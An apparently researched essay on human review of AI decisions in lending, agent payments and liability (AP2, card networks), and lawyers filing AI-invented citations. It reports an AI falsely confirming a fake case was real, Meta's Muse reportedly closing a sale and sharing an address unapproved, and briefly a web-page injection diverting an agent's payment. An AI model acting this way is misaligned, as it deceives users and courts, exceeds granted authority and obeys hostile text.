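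In July 2024 the lender began explicitly counting defaults in officers' evaluations. Officers then made better use of what they learned from applicants, but complexity and fatigue did more harm, perhaps because the work had become more demanding. These findings are correlations, not experimental results. The study also leaves out applicants the officers refused, so it shows the effect on profit much better than the effect on people who deserved a loan but did not get one.

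Simpler AI advice may also help. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose replacing a detailed AI score with a few broad categories, with boundaries chosen to offset people's typical errors in using the score. For example, a reviewer who sees "uncertain" instead of a score of 540 might spend more time on the documents. Dreyfuss and Hoong demonstrated the method in a randomised experiment with professional loan specialists.

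Two studies outside lending have similar findings. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases against a list of legal requirements, with help from an AI assistant that was more accurate than they were alone. They caught most of its mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than its wrong advice hurt them. Each requirement gave them something specific to check, unlike the general question of whether someone deserves a loan. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were more likely to override wrong AI advice when money was at stake, but were still less willing to admit uncertainty than people without AI. Lenders could give reviewers a third option besides approving or refusing a loan, such as asking the applicant for another document.

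### What a reviewer can and cannot correct

Reviewers can catch some errors by finding a missing document, asking the applicant a question or noticing reasons that contradict each other. A lender with limited staff could have them review only the doubtful refusals, but under British law the other refusals would count as solely automated, so the lender would have to offer the safeguards that apply to such decisions.

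Discrimination is much harder to see in individual files. Suppose an agent refuses 30% of men and 36% of women with similar finances. A reviewer who looks at ten of each will see about three refused men and three or four refused women, which looks normal. Among 5,000 of each, the difference is 300 refusals, which is almost certainly not due to chance. Someone has to compare the totals, as Gaudeul and colleagues recommend, because even careful review of single applications can't replace that comparison. The American change to Regulation B makes this check less likely.

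Human review can reassure customers without improving the decision. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on investment advice at a large European savings bank. Giving a human adviser the final say over the AI's advice did not reduce the quality of the advice, and customers trusted it more. That trust benefits customers if the advice is good, but it may discourage loan applicants from challenging a mistake if the lender's reviewers merely confirm refusals.

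An appeal lets the applicant, who knows most about the application, point out mistakes. The car buyer knows about the second account, and a reviewer who hears about it can fix the error in minutes. But few people may appeal. Suppose a lender is about to wrongly refuse 30 applicants. If reviewers check every refusal before it goes out and catch half of the mistakes, 15 applicants get their loans. If the lender waits for appeals instead and a fifth of the 30 appeal, at most six get loans.

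Applicants also have to recognise the mistake. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* tested whether consumers could spot errors in AI-assisted credit decisions. According to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, listing the data the algorithm had used made it harder for consumers to notice incorrect data, though it helped them challenge flawed logic. A letter stating "we calculated your monthly income as €2,100" would probably alert the car buyer to the mistake, while one that only mentions "income, employment and credit history" would not. A lender should test the wording on customers before using it.

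Even a few appeals can help other applicants. In its draft, the ICO advises firms to look for problems in the system if reviewers regularly change the system's decisions. If the car buyer's appeal shows that the agent overlooks second accounts, the lender can search its other refusals for the same error and reopen the affected cases, including those of applicants who never complained.

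## Agents that pay on a customer's behalf: permission and liability

The agent that refused the car loan worked for the lender, but customers now have their own agents, such as Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini, which can shop and pay for them. Only the customer can then approve a purchase, and they may want to approve it once, in advance, and leave the rest to the agent. If the agent buys the wrong thing, payment law often helps the customer little, because it mainly protects people whose money someone else has taken.

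### A purchase made while the customer is asleep

Suppose a customer in Boston wants to fly to Denver on 12 March for under $400. Fares are too high today, so she asks her AI agent to buy a ticket when the price drops. At 3 a.m. it buys a non-refundable ticket for $360, but the flight is on 5 March.

Google announced an open standard for such purchases, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure sign-in, now develops it further. The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the customer allowed. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how a purchase works when the customer is absent:

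1. **Instruction.** The agent turns the request into a set of limits and repeats back what it expects to buy. The customer reads this on a screen that must run on ordinary software, without an AI model, and confirms with a fingerprint, for example. This creates two "open" mandates, one for what the agent may buy and one for how it may pay.
2. **Choice.** The agent finds a ticket, and the airline sends a signed offer. The agent then signs two "closed" mandates for that exact offer.
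3. **Checks.** The customer's digital wallet checks the payment against her limits and issues a payment token. The airline checks the order against the limits on what the agent may buy.
4. **Payment.** The airline's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order and takes the money. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

The closed mandates contain a hash of the offer, like the manager's approval in the Singapore example, so nobody can swap the ticket afterwards. The open mandates work only with this agent's key and should expire as soon as the task allows.

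All these checks can succeed and the customer can still get a ticket for the wrong date. AP2 defines limits on the seller, the items, the amount, the total budget, the payment method and the date of payment, but not on the date of travel or whether the ticket is refundable. Developers can add new kinds of limit if software can test them. The limit on items might also restrict the travel date if the airline gives each day's flight its own code. However, the agent draws up the list of acceptable codes, so if it has misread the date, it will list flights on 5 March, and the customer will have to notice the mistake.

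The airline can also make the customer come back and confirm, for instance when a request such as "a flight under $400" does not name a specific product. But an airline that expects to keep the $360 either way has little reason to interrupt the sale.

### What a signed mandate proves

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show which limits someone signed, which agent bought the ticket and what the airline offered. They are strong evidence against a customer who falsely denies giving permission, and against an agent that spent $600.

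The mandate is much weaker evidence of what the customer meant. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not standardise how the agent works out what the customer wants or how disputes are decided. If the customer typed "12 March" but the screen she signed mentioned only Denver and $400, the mandate does not record the date. In *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, Wagner and Mushahwar expect the hard question in such disputes to be whether anyone can prove what the customer authorised.

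AP2 also has a version in which the agent's provider signs in place of the customer. The signature then proves only that the provider recorded her consent, so it is of little use in a dispute between her and the provider.

Storing the customer's original words with the mandate would help, but it would somewhat reduce her privacy, since AP2 is designed to hide the content of her conversations with the agent from the other companies involved.

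The card networks have their own schemes. Visa requires companies that offer paying agents to register, authenticate the customer's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that Mastercard's Agent Tokens link a particular agent to a customer's account and the permissions the customer gave. Both networks' tokens hide the card number and carry data on what the customer wants and how much the agent may spend, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*.

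| Scheme | What it can help prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The purchase stayed within the signed limits | That the limits matched the customer's request |
| Visa | A registered provider recorded an instruction and applied controls | That the provider's agent understood the instruction |
| Mastercard | A particular agent had permission to use this account | That this was the purchase the customer wanted |

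This evidence mostly helps sellers and banks. When a US bank refunds a customer for an unauthorised card payment, it can often recover the money from the seller through a chargeback, unless the seller can show that the payment was authorised. A signed mandate makes that easier to show. If all the signatures are valid, the most likely remaining explanation is that the agent misinterpreted the customer's instructions, which leaves a dispute between the customer and the agent's provider.

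### Unauthorised payments and mistaken ones

A payment is unauthorised if someone made it without the customer's permission, as a thief does with a stolen card, and the bank normally has to refund it. If the customer gave permission but got the wrong thing, such as a flight on the wrong day, the payment is authorised but mistaken, and she has to seek her money from the seller or the agent's provider. This makes some sense, because a bank can check who is paying but cannot know which day a customer wants to fly.

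In the United States, the rule depends on how the customer paid. Regulation E covers debit cards and transfers from bank accounts. FBT Gibbons' *The payment infrastructure layer* explains that the regulation defines an unauthorised transfer as one initiated by a person other than the consumer. That person must also lack actual authority. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the bank could argue that the customer made the payment herself, using software. Even if the agent's provider counts as the person who initiated the payment, she would probably have no claim against her bank. Goodwin concludes that the law presumes a payment is authorised when the customer has supplied credentials for an agent to pay with, even if the agent exceeds what she intended.

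Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, whether a charge was authorized depends on whether whoever paid had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks an agent that goes beyond its instructions arguably still has such authority. But a cardholder can also dispute a charge for something she did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If she wins, the seller usually bears the loss. Here her case looks weak, because the airline sold a seat on 5 March, is ready to provide it, and has a signed offer as proof.

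Her best protection comes from aviation rules. Airlines selling tickets in the United States generally have to let customers either hold a fare or cancel without charge for 24 hours, if the flight is at least a week away. If the airline allows cancellation and she reads the receipt at breakfast, she can probably get her $360 back, but probably not if she reads it a week later.

In Britain, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it. If she did not, her bank must normally refund her by the end of the next working day, and she bears at most £35 of the loss unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. EU law is similar, with a limit of €50. A record that the payment passed the bank's checks does not by itself prove that the customer consented.

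The meaning of consent is less clear when the customer is absent. Payment Expert (2026) points out that the British rule was designed for people making deliberate decisions. Pinsent Masons gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend £100 a month without specifically authorising any one payment. For the ticket, though, the bank could point to a mandate that allowed a flight below a certain price. Under British and EU law, a customer can also get a refund if she agreed to a card payment without knowing the exact amount and the seller took more than she could reasonably have expected. That rule would not help with a ticket booked for the wrong date.

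Other British protections fit the example no better. Banks must reimburse most people tricked into sending a bank transfer to a fraudster, and Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might treat fraud involving agents in a similar way. This could help if a fake shop fooled the agent, but the airline is genuine. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company share the seller's liability on purchases between £100 and £30,000. The consumer group Which? says it is not yet known whether this covers purchases through an AI platform, according to Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026). Even if it does, the airline has not broken its contract. The usual 14-day right to cancel online purchases does not apply to air tickets.

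| What happened | Who probably bears the loss in the US | Who probably bears the loss in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card | The bank or the seller, above a small cap | The bank or the seller, above £35 |
| The agent bought the wrong date within its limits | The customer | The customer |
| The agent exceeded its spending limit | Often the customer, if she supplied the credentials | Unclear, but she can argue that her consent stopped at the limit |
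| The airline cancelled the flight | The airline | The airline |

The customer may still have a claim against the agent's provider, though few people will sue over $360. Goodwin considers this liability the main unsettled risk in the United States, since following a card network's rules does not protect a provider from claims that its agent exceeded its authority.

### When the customer hands over a password

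A mandate can limit an agent to buying one flight under $400, but an agent with the customer's password can do everything she can. *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the bank cannot tell such an agent from the customer. In the United States, she generally remains responsible for what the agent does until she tells the bank that it no longer has permission, and deleting the app does not notify the bank.

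In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they would not let outside agents log in with customers' passwords. Wells Fargo allows it at the customer's risk. Its terms, which took effect on 24 November, treat every transaction by an agent as authorised. JPMorgan's new terms, due on 1 January 2027, similarly treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. American banks cannot use a contract to take away customers' rights under Regulation E, so these terms matter most where the law is unclear.

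A hijacked agent is one such case. If hidden instructions on a shop's web page make the agent send $2,000 to a criminal, the bank can argue that the customer gave the agent access, and the customer can argue that she never gave the criminal access. Lawyers disagree about how much liability banks face. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warned that agents could dramatically increase it, while Goodwin regards disputes between customers and banks as largely settled in the banks' favour. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling payment disputes, notes that regulators have not yet applied the authority tests in either regulation to AI agents.

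In a British pilot, a Papa John's agent ordered nine mini pizzas and paid from a customer's Lloyds account without the customer's password, under a mandate the customer had set up with the bank. Lloyds checks each payment against the customer's limits and declines any that exceed them, and the customer can cancel the mandate in the banking app, according to The Paypers' *Papa John's, TrueLayer test AI-led Pay by Bank* (2026). This runtime check caps the loss, but it would not stop the agent from buying the wrong pizza within those limits.

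### Who should pay for an agent's mistake

Some American banks plan to tell customers that letting an agent use a card is like lending it to a friend or relative, Mint reports. The comparison is only partly fair, because a friend who booked the wrong date might offer to cover the loss. Meta's help centre makes the user responsible for all of Muse's transactions and for correcting its errors, according to Infobae's *Cómo usar un agente de IA para comprar sin perder el control* (2026). In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority has made Meta change its terms so that it must use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse. The terms still warn that Muse may not complete actions as intended, so it is uncertain how much a customer could recover.

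American Express has gone furthest among the card networks. It has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* (2026). The value of that promise depends on what counts as erroneous, such as whether it includes a ticket bought for the wrong date by an agent that stayed within its limits. Rishi Chhabra, who runs Visa in India, accepts that the existing liability rules were made for people and will have to change. Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, finds that the three networks' frameworks mostly do not settle who bears a disputed loss.

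Six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, published principles for agent purchases in September. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), they called the present allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient". Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out of accounts, since an agent could move idle savings to a better rate elsewhere. By one estimate, such transfers would cost US banks $47 billion a year.

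In a YouGov poll of 2,184 UK adults for the payments company GoCardless (2026), 44% said the company providing the AI agent should put a payment mistake right, and 22% said the payer should be accountable for having given permission.

Nirav Kamdar, chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, proposes a way to divide liability (Lukka, 2026, *BFSI Summit*). A customer who leaves a safeguard out of the mandate could be responsible, while the regulated company behind the agent could pay if the agent goes outside a clear mandate. This division works well when an agent spends $600 despite a $400 limit. In the flight example, however, the agent wrote the mandate and left out the date, so the customer would pay for the agent's omission.

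Judging the agent by the customer's original instruction would be fairer. If the provider's records show that she asked for 12 March, the provider should refund her, because it keeps the records and can improve the agent. If she never gave a date, she should bear the loss. The main objection is that some customers will blame the agent when they have changed their minds. Greenwood, in *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, warns that unclear rules allow such false claims to increase. A record of the instruction would show that many of these claims are false.

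### Rule changes and incidents in 2026

No law in force in the United States, Britain or the EU is written specifically for purchases by agents, according to Chargeflow. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided who pays for an agent's mistaken purchase. Payment executives told reporters that agents' purchases were leading to more returns than customers' own, and to more fraud, including orders from fake shops that never deliver.

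In a well-publicised complaint about Muse, Matt J. Robb said the agent agreed to sell his keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, gave the buyer his address and arranged a collection that he had not approved. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* suggests that Muse may have treated permission to negotiate as permission to close the deal. The account rests on Robb's screenshots, which do not show why Muse acted as it did.

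Britain is furthest along in reviewing its payment rules. In July, HM Treasury asked in *Modernising payment services regulation* whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October. The government has already decided to remove the detailed authentication requirements from legislation so that the FCA can write more flexible ones, according to Mondaq's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026). The new regime is meant to be in force by the end of 2028, though that date could slip, according to Mondaq's *To Modernity And Beyond!* (2026).

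In the meantime, the FCA has left many of these decisions to firms. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that on 24 November, the day Muse launched in Britain, the FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs and what liabilities would follow. The FCA also told consumers to check what protection they have, if any. In the United States, the OCC's November framework puts autonomous payment agents in its highest risk tier but gives customers no right to a refund.

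### Whether customers should confirm every purchase

The leading products still normally ask before they buy. Gemini lets the user set a spending cap and asks for confirmation before buying. Meta says Muse always seeks approval before a purchase, and it did so when Reuters gave it $200 to spend on presents (*Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?*, 2026). Both companies offer an "always allow" setting for some actions. Google does not recommend using this setting for actions that involve money but does not prevent it, according to Infobae.

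Some sellers rule out agents entirely. Amazon blocks Muse, and United Airlines has said it will stop personal AI assistants from booking tickets.

Confirmation is cheap for the customer. Suppose it takes 30 seconds, she values her time at $20 an hour, 2% of the agent's purchases are wrong and she catches 70% of those. By the formula for the treasury manager's reviews, confirming is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about

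$0.17 / (0.02 × 0.7) ≈ $12

Confirming the $360 ticket takes 17 cents' worth of her time and saves about $5 on average. Confirming groceries that she can return at a cost of $5 saves only 7 cents.

The sum leaves out the chance that, while she is asleep, the fare may rise again or concert tickets may sell out. The Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* argues more broadly that an agent is much less useful if the customer has to confirm every action. Customers also tire of frequent requests, as a firm's approvers do.

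Confirmation can also affect liability. Media Drum World warns that a customer who taps "yes" on a wrong order may find it harder to argue later that the mistake was not hers. If the request reads "Flight to Denver, $360. Approve?", she could be blamed for a wrong date she was never shown. A useful request would show the travel date and refund terms next to her original instructions.

Providers could reasonably skip confirmation for repeat orders that are cheap to return, and require it for a new seller, a non-refundable purchase or any important detail the customer did not specify. For a purchase that cannot wait, the customer could set conditions in advance. For example, she might allow the agent to buy a ticket overnight, but only a refundable one, even if it costs $30 more.

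## Court filings with invented authorities: when a lawyer's signature fails as a check

A lawyer who signs a court document vouches for it to a judge, and the client and the opponent also rely on that signature. A careless signature can therefore harm more people than a shopper's approval of the wrong ticket, which mostly costs the shopper money. Since 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves have repeatedly filed documents citing cases that AI had invented. Some of the lawyers had signed without looking up any of the cases.

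### What the signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules for US federal courts, a lawyer who signs, files or later argues for a document certifies that they have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and believe that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal points. They do not guarantee that the argument is right. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps relying on a case after learning that it is fake breaks the rule again. The law firm is normally jointly responsible for violations.

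Lawyers had to sign pleadings long before anyone designed approval steps for software. Rule 11 has required a signature since 1938, and courts of equity required one long before that.

*Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025) sets out similar duties for English lawyers under their professional codes. Barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court or draft arguments that are not properly arguable, and solicitors remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf. Lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on a colleague's AI research, must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. If they fail in these duties, the court can refer them to their regulator, order them to pay costs or, in serious cases, start contempt proceedings against them.

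Courts normally accept a document without checking whether the lawyer made any inquiry before signing it. They tend to find out only when someone looks for a cited case and cannot find it.

### Mata v. Avianca: a review for style

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca argued he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, researched a response with ChatGPT and wrote it himself. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the response on 1 March 2023. According to Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, LoDuca read the document for flow and grammar but checked none of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, although he knew Schwartz did not practise in federal court.

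Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. When the judge ordered copies of the decisions, the two lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had produced. Schwartz had looked for one of the cases, *Varghese*, without finding it. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and the chatbot answered that it was. The lawyers did not admit what had happened until 25 May.

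Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each real judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had owned up early. He found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by making no inquiry.

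Invented cases are hard to get rid of. The lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of them as authorities in their own brief, then corrected it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, briefly added the full text of *Varghese* because the judge had attached it to his ruling, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts.

### Ayinde v. Haringey: nobody checked the specialist

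Frederick Ayinde wanted the London Borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed his case. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, drafted and signed the grounds of his claim, which cited five cases that did not exist. She also wrote that the council had a duty to house him, when the law only gave it the power to do so. Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had instructed her, relied on barristers for specialist law and did not check their citations.

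The council's solicitor asked for the cases on 4 February 2025. A month later the law centre sent a reply, drafted by Forey, that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". Victor Amadigwe, the supervising solicitor, had approved the draft with a single instruction to change "I" and "me" to "we".

A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. In June 2025 a higher panel of two judges referred Forey and Amadigwe to their regulators but cleared the paralegal, who had passed every question on to them. The panel found enough evidence to start contempt proceedings against Forey but decided not to, partly because of doubts about how well her chambers had supervised her. Forey denied using AI, and the court did not determine whether she had.

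In a second case decided with it, a claim for £89.4 million, a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was dealing with the application.

Sharp notes that plenty of guidance on AI already existed and concludes that guidance alone is insufficient. Heads of chambers and managing partners must now take "practical and effective measures" to ensure everyone complies, and in future cases the court will ask whether they did. The judgment lets them choose the measures. Amadigwe responded by telling colleagues to check every citation from every barrister, a measure that is at least easy to verify.

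### Johnson v. Dunn: the junior did not check the partner

Butler Snow, a large American firm, had warned all its lawyers about invented citations in June 2023. Its policy required them to get written permission to use ChatGPT-like tools for research and to check the results fully. In May 2025, three of its lawyers were defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a claim by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson.

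The Northern District of Alabama's *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) describes how five false citations got into two motions. William Cranford drafted both and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them or following the firm's policy. Cranford corrected the grammar, signed the motions and filed them. He did not normally check citations a partner had added. William Lunsford, the head of the practice group, did not read one motion, skimmed the other, and replied within about 15 minutes that he had no changes.

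Cranford and Lunsford each had an apparently sensible reason not to check the new citations. Cranford assumed that a partner's citations were sound, and Lunsford assumed that Reeves had already reviewed the draft. Law firms expect senior lawyers to check junior lawyers' work, so when a senior lawyer made the last change, nobody was responsible for checking it. A maker-checker control would have required someone other than Reeves, of any rank, to look up the new cases.

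Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. They also had to send the order to the client, opponent and judge in every case they were working on. She rejected the firm's argument that real cases supported the same points, calling this "pure luck".

She released the firm without a sanction. Rule 11 holds firms jointly responsible, but it does not apply to motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, so she had to use the court's inherent powers. Sanctions under those powers require bad faith or something close to it, and she found that the firm had acted reasonably.

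### Sullivan & Cromwell: a second review that also failed

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American law firm, filed an emergency motion with invented citations in a cross-border bankruptcy case in New York. Legal Cheek reports that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist.

Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell prepared the motion without following the firm's AI rules. A secondary review missed the errors, according to Mukunda's *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* (2026). Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads the restructuring practice, apologised to the judge on 18 April and admitted that the firm had not properly reviewed the citations, as Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports. He attached a list of the errors. The firm reviewed its other filings in the matter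 and found no more errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). It is unclear whether the judge imposed a sanction.

Opposing lawyers caught the fakes in all four of these cases. In Sullivan & Cromwell's case, it was Boies Schiller Flexner, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Relying on opposing lawyers to catch fakes is uncomfortable, particularly as Sullivan & Cromwell's motion asked for relief *ex parte*, meaning before the court had heard the other side. Judges sometimes find the errors themselves. In 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noticed problems when it first looked at one party's briefs and eventually listed over two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations.

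### How many cases there are, and what the count means

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the most widely used count of such cases. It had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin records court decisions about AI-generated fake citations and other invented material, including real cases that a party misrepresented. Some entries are included because a court implied that someone used AI, rather than because anyone admitted it. The count excludes errors that nobody noticed or no court wrote about.

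Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or their teams, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, so the British figures are not directly comparable with Charlotin's.

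Charlotin's total grew from 234 when Manasco ruled in July 2025, according to EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* (2025), to about 712 that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). More use of AI, more errors and more detection probably all contributed, but the count doesn't show how much each did, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many fakes went unnoticed. Even for published American decisions, totals differ by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058, Lexis had flagged 889 and Westlaw 797.

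The total is still rising, but new cases have become less frequent. Robert counts 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools. This is plausible, since lawyers' use of AI does not appear to have fallen. In a summer 2026 survey, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

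The latest figures will probably rise as Charlotin finds older decisions. The four quarters of 2026 add up to 1,390 cases, which leaves 944 from before 2026. But the database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025, so roughly 230 of those seem to have been added later. A similar delay would affect the fourth quarter of 2026 most. The drop from the first quarter to the third is therefore better evidence of improvement than the apparent steep fall since October.

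Fewer fake citations also don't necessarily mean fewer errors. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports a legal scholar's warning that the risks now go beyond invented material. A misread case is less likely to end up in the database because the opponent has to read the case to notice the error.

### Which checks catch which errors

The table expands on one by Hicks, who works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs the free case database CourtListener.

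| Error | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | One of the five in Ayinde's claim | Searching a database for the name and number together |
| False quotation | Words that no judge wrote | Searching the text of the decision |
| Real case, wrong point | A sentencing appeal cited on the exchange of evidence | Reading the case |
| Bad law | A decision that a higher court has overturned | A citator, which tracks what later courts did with a case |
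| Weak or missing argument | A concession the client did not need to make | A lawyer who knows the law and the client's case |

Software can do the first check for a whole brief at once. CourtListener's tool for developers compares citations with more than 18 million in its records and flags any it cannot find. But the check has to compare case names as well as numbers, because one of Forey's invented cases had the number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates.

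Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors from American cases. Of these, 53% were invented citations, 20% were false quotations and 26% were misrepresentations of real cases. Software could therefore have flagged nearly three quarters of the errors with simple searches, but catching the misrepresentations required someone to understand the cited decision. Since invented cases are the easiest to spot, misrepresentations probably make up a larger share of the errors that courts never notice.

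Spot checks are less likely to catch fake citations when a filing contains few of them. In the £89.4 million claim, 18 of the 45 citations were fake, so checking five at random would have had about a 93% chance of finding at least one. If only one had been fake, the chance would have been 11%. As AI tools improve, lawyers have more reason to check every citation, even though each check is less likely to find a fake.

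Asking the AI to check itself is much weaker, as Schwartz discovered. A British tax tribunal had suggested telling AI tools not to answer when unsure and asking them about the weaknesses of an argument. Sharp disagreed that these steps materially reduce the risk and insisted on comparing the output with an authoritative source.

### When an agent prepares the whole filing

Schwartz and Reeves each asked a chatbot for cases and put the results into a document. An agent could do the research, write the brief, fill in the signature block and prepare the upload in one run. The lawyer might not see the brief until an hour before the deadline, when it is already polished and has 30 citations.

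Such an agent could make fewer mistakes like those in these four cases. Hicks describes a connector that lets AI assistants search CourtListener directly, and an agent could routinely look up every citation. A firm should still run the final check outside the agent, as Singapore's design does for payments, and block the filing if any citation fails to match. Otherwise the lawyer has to rely on the agent's own report that it did the search.

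However, the lawyer would lose some useful warning signs. Schwartz's failed search for *Varghese* should have stopped him. An agent that could not find a case might replace it with a real but less relevant one, and the lawyer would never learn that the search had failed. A good system would therefore show its failed searches and, for each citation, show the sentence in the brief next to the passage that supposedly supports it.

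That layout helps with misread cases but not with missing ones, which tests suggest are common in AI legal work. Research Hicks cites found that even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from a client's earlier filings or relied on decisions a court had set aside. To catch this, the lawyer has to think about what the brief should contain before reading what the agent wrote.

The signature could also become automatic. Cranford mistakenly put a colleague's name on a motion the colleague had never seen, and an agent working from a template could do this in every case. The agent should therefore have no access to the lawyer's filing account. The lawyer's approval should apply only to the exact version reviewed. Any later change should require a fresh check, even if a partner makes it at 2:45 on a Sunday morning, which is when Reeves returned one of the drafts.

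Full review will take much longer than the drafting. At five minutes for each of 30 citations, a lawyer would spend two and a half hours checking a brief the agent may have written in 20 minutes. Rule 11 does not specify how long a reasonable inquiry takes, but a lawyer who ran the software and read none of the cases would need a lenient judge to find that inquiry reasonable. LoDuca was penalized partly because he had not read a single case.

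### Punishing lawyers or putting duties on firms

Manasco argued that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, "there would not be so many cases to cite". Most of the penalties she reviewed were between $500 and $5,000. Suppose checking a brief takes two hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, and one unchecked brief in 100 leads to a sanction. For a lawyer who cares only about money, skipping the check pays unless the sanction costs more than

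$600 / 0.01 = $60,000

On these invented figures, a $5,000 fine is far too small, while disqualification from a large case might be enough.

But few lawyers who filed fake cases seem to have made this calculation. Schwartz testified that he never thought ChatGPT could make up a case, and Cranford did not know that Reeves had used it. A heavier penalty might have made Cranford more careful about partners' additions, but it could not have made Schwartz guard against a risk he had not recognised. Lawyers can hardly claim ignorance of that risk now.

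Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, question whether sanctions as harsh as those in *Johnson v. Dunn* are justified when the substantive harm is typically minimal, and stress the difference between recklessness and honest mistakes. Their objection has some force when a lawyer checks 40 citations and misses one. It is weaker when nobody checked any, because the opponent and the court then have to check them, and the harm is small only if they do.

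The number of cases is also poor evidence that fines failed, because use of AI was growing quickly and the database does not include lawyers who were deterred. The fall in 2026 does not prove that tougher sanctions worked either, since AI tools improved at the same time. A better test would compare lawyers with people representing themselves, who use similar tools but have no licence to lose. If cases involving lawyers fell much faster than cases involving self-represented people, sanctions would be a likely reason.

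There is little evidence that duties on firms work either. Butler Snow and Sullivan & Cromwell both had written policies, and Sullivan & Cromwell also had a second review. Their failures are a good argument against relying on rules that a hurried lawyer can ignore, but they are weak evidence about whether mandatory checks would work if lawyers could not skip them. Butler Snow promised such a check when the judge first demanded an explanation, saying it would review every authority in every document before filing.

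It will be hard to tell whether Butler Snow's new protocol works. An outside firm checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 of the lawyers' earlier filings and found no other invented ones. Because such failures are so rare, Butler Snow could go years without another even if the protocol doesn't help. It could learn sooner by testing whether reviewers catch planted false citations, as a firm can test payment approvers with false requests.

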